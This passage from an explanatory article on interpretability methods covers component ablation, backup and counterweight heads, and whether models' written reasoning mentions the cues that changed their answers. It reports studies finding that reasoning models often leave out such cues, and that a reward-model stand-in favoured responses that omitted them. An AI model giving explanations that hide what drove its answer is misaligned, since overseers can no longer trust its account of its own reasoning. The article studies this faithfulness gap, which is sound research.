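Removing one component can also change how another behaves. In GPT-2 small, three heads do much of the copying of "Mary" to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each group separately.

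Testing only one group at a time would underestimate both. Gong and colleagues therefore removed the three main heads first, then ranked the remaining heads by how much more each mattered than before. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Researchers must already know the main heads to use the ranking, so it can only complete an explanation they have begun.

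Backups usually compensate for only part of a lost contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate of about 70%, which leaves a visible effect in most cases. But if a cue's effect is small to begin with, a reduction of that size could easily make it indistinguishable from noise.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent repair is not repair. Suppose component A adds 3 to the score for the right answer, and component B always subtracts a third of whatever A adds. The score is then 2. Removing A also removes B's subtraction, so the score falls by 2 rather than 3. Something seems to have made up for a third of the loss, but the way B responds to A has not changed.

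To test this, they studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. The researchers gradually varied the signal from these neurons, from its normal strength through neutral to its opposite. Most of the later components responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure should stay constant at first and then jump. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the neurons.

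The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, holding the backup heads at their original outputs after the main heads were removed lowered the preference for "Mary" by another 0.57. This shows that the change in the backup heads' output helped preserve the preference, but it doesn't show that they had been dormant, because holding B at its usual opposition in the example above would also lower the score. But the backup heads as a group already favoured "Mary" and then favoured it more, so they did more than stop opposing it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* allows for this, since a component can support an answer on balance while responding negatively to another component.

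Both processes can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one by one from Pythia-410M, a small open model. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four GPT-2 backup heads that most resemble the main heads had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present. Even a well-documented "backup" head may therefore not act as a substitute in every experiment.

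If a substitute takes over when a component is removed, the cue still influences the answer by another route, but if a counterweight weakens instead, the removal may have stopped the cue's influence altogether. Researchers can check directly for remaining influence by repeating the prompt experiment after the removal. If changing the cue still changes the answers, some route remains.

### Does the model mention the cue?

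Asking a model to explain its answer is much easier than patching its components, and models that reason in writing often produce an explanation without being asked. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether these explanations include a cue that changed the answer. They asked each question with and without a cue, kept the cases in which the model switched to the answer the cue favoured, and had another language model judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence. Merely repeating the cue did not count.

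| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A black square that marked the right option in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", the models rarely or never acknowledged it. The reasoning models acknowledged cues more often than the others overall, but explanations often omitted a cue even when it had changed the answer.

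Some explanations that left out the cue were probably accurate, because the cue hadn't caused the switch. The models changed their answers on 1% to 5% of questions through instability alone, and on 10% to 30% when a cue was present. In the worst case, half of the switches could have been accidental, although the real share must be lower because an accidental change would also have to land on the cued option. Accidental switches therefore cannot explain why the rates of mentioning the cue were near zero.

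Chua and Evans suspect that training is part of why models don't mention the cue. When they asked GPT-4o to score responses as a reward model would, it gave higher scores to those that left out the cue. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for the developers' unreleased reward models.

These were early reasoning models, and the rates may not hold for current ones. Eftekharizadeh cites a later study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged hints they had used in only a minority of cases. Eftekharizadeh's own measurements, from 2026, are lower still. The expert's endorsement of a wrong option made three models choose it 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but the models credited the expert in only 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of their explanations. These models were small, had their reasoning switched off, and explained themselves after answering, in at most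 48 tokens. The explan percentages also include questions on which the endorsement had made no difference. The lower rates are therefore not evidence that models have become less likely to mention cues since Chua and Evans's study.

Mentioning a cue doesn't prove that the model used it either. For instance, Qwen3-32B's remark about the Krka's waterfalls does not show that fame decided its answer. Knowing which mentions to believe requires separate evidence that the cue had an effect. Chua and Evans get that evidence from a switch in the model's answer, then compare the written reasoning with it.

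### Testing claims about self-explanation

An explanation that doesn't mention the expert might still depend internally on the expert's opinion. The model could draw again on whatever produced its answer, or it could invent a plausible reason from the answer alone. The text would look the same in both cases. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh proposed distinguishing them by requiring any internal effect to clearly exceed that of a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about the cue.

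The control can change the conclusion. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which a model answered into the run in which it explained its answer. This changed how likely the explanation's first word was by an amount that looked substantial (0.194 on the study's scale). But copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option had almost the same effect (0.189), so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, whatever cue they carried.

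None of the first three models met the standard. A fourth, the 1-billion-parameter Llama, met it on one test, in which replacing the signal for the expert's choice had about 0.05% of the effect of changing that choice in the prompt. However, the replacement also changed the activations about three times as much as one control did and twelve times as much as the other, so it may have had a greater effect than the controls only because it was a larger disturbance.

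A second problem is that changing which option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer being explained. In every comparison, the model explained the same wrong answer, X, while the expert named either X or another wrong option, X′. A model that responded only to disagreement, regardless of which option the expert named, could produce the same result. Eftekharizadeh accepts that the design cannot separate the two effects.

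A factorial design could separate the effect of which option the expert names from the effect of the expert agreeing with the answer the model has to explain. Suppose that answer is X in half of the trials and X′ in the other half, and the expert names each option equally often in both halves. Moving the expert from X to X′ then turns agreement into disagreement when the answer is X, and does the reverse when the answer is X′. Averaging over both answers cancels the effect of agreement and leaves the effect of the named option.

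The cue could still influence the explanations of a model that fails the standard, either through a part of the network that the study did not test or in a form that a single direction does not capture. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that causal use was "not established" for the first three models.

### What internal evidence adds to experiments on inputs

Internal evidence can help in the case of the two agreeing experts. One could run a prompt in which the geographer and the surveyor both choose the Danube, then replace the activations at the surveyor's sentence with those from a prompt in which the surveyor chose the Nile. If the model ignores the surveyor once the geographer has answered, the change should fade before it reaches the components that produce the answer. If the model combines the two opinions, the change should reach a component that also responds to the geographer's opinion,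 even if the answer stays the same.

But researchers still have to change the experts' opinions in the prompt to learn whether those opinions affect the answer at all. Eshuijs and colleagues knew that the actors' names mattered before they looked for the heads. Without a known effect, they could not have judged the result of switching the heads off. Patching results also apply only to the kinds of prompt that researchers used. For a closed model, outsiders usually cannot inspect or change the activations, so changing the prompt may be the only causal test they can run.
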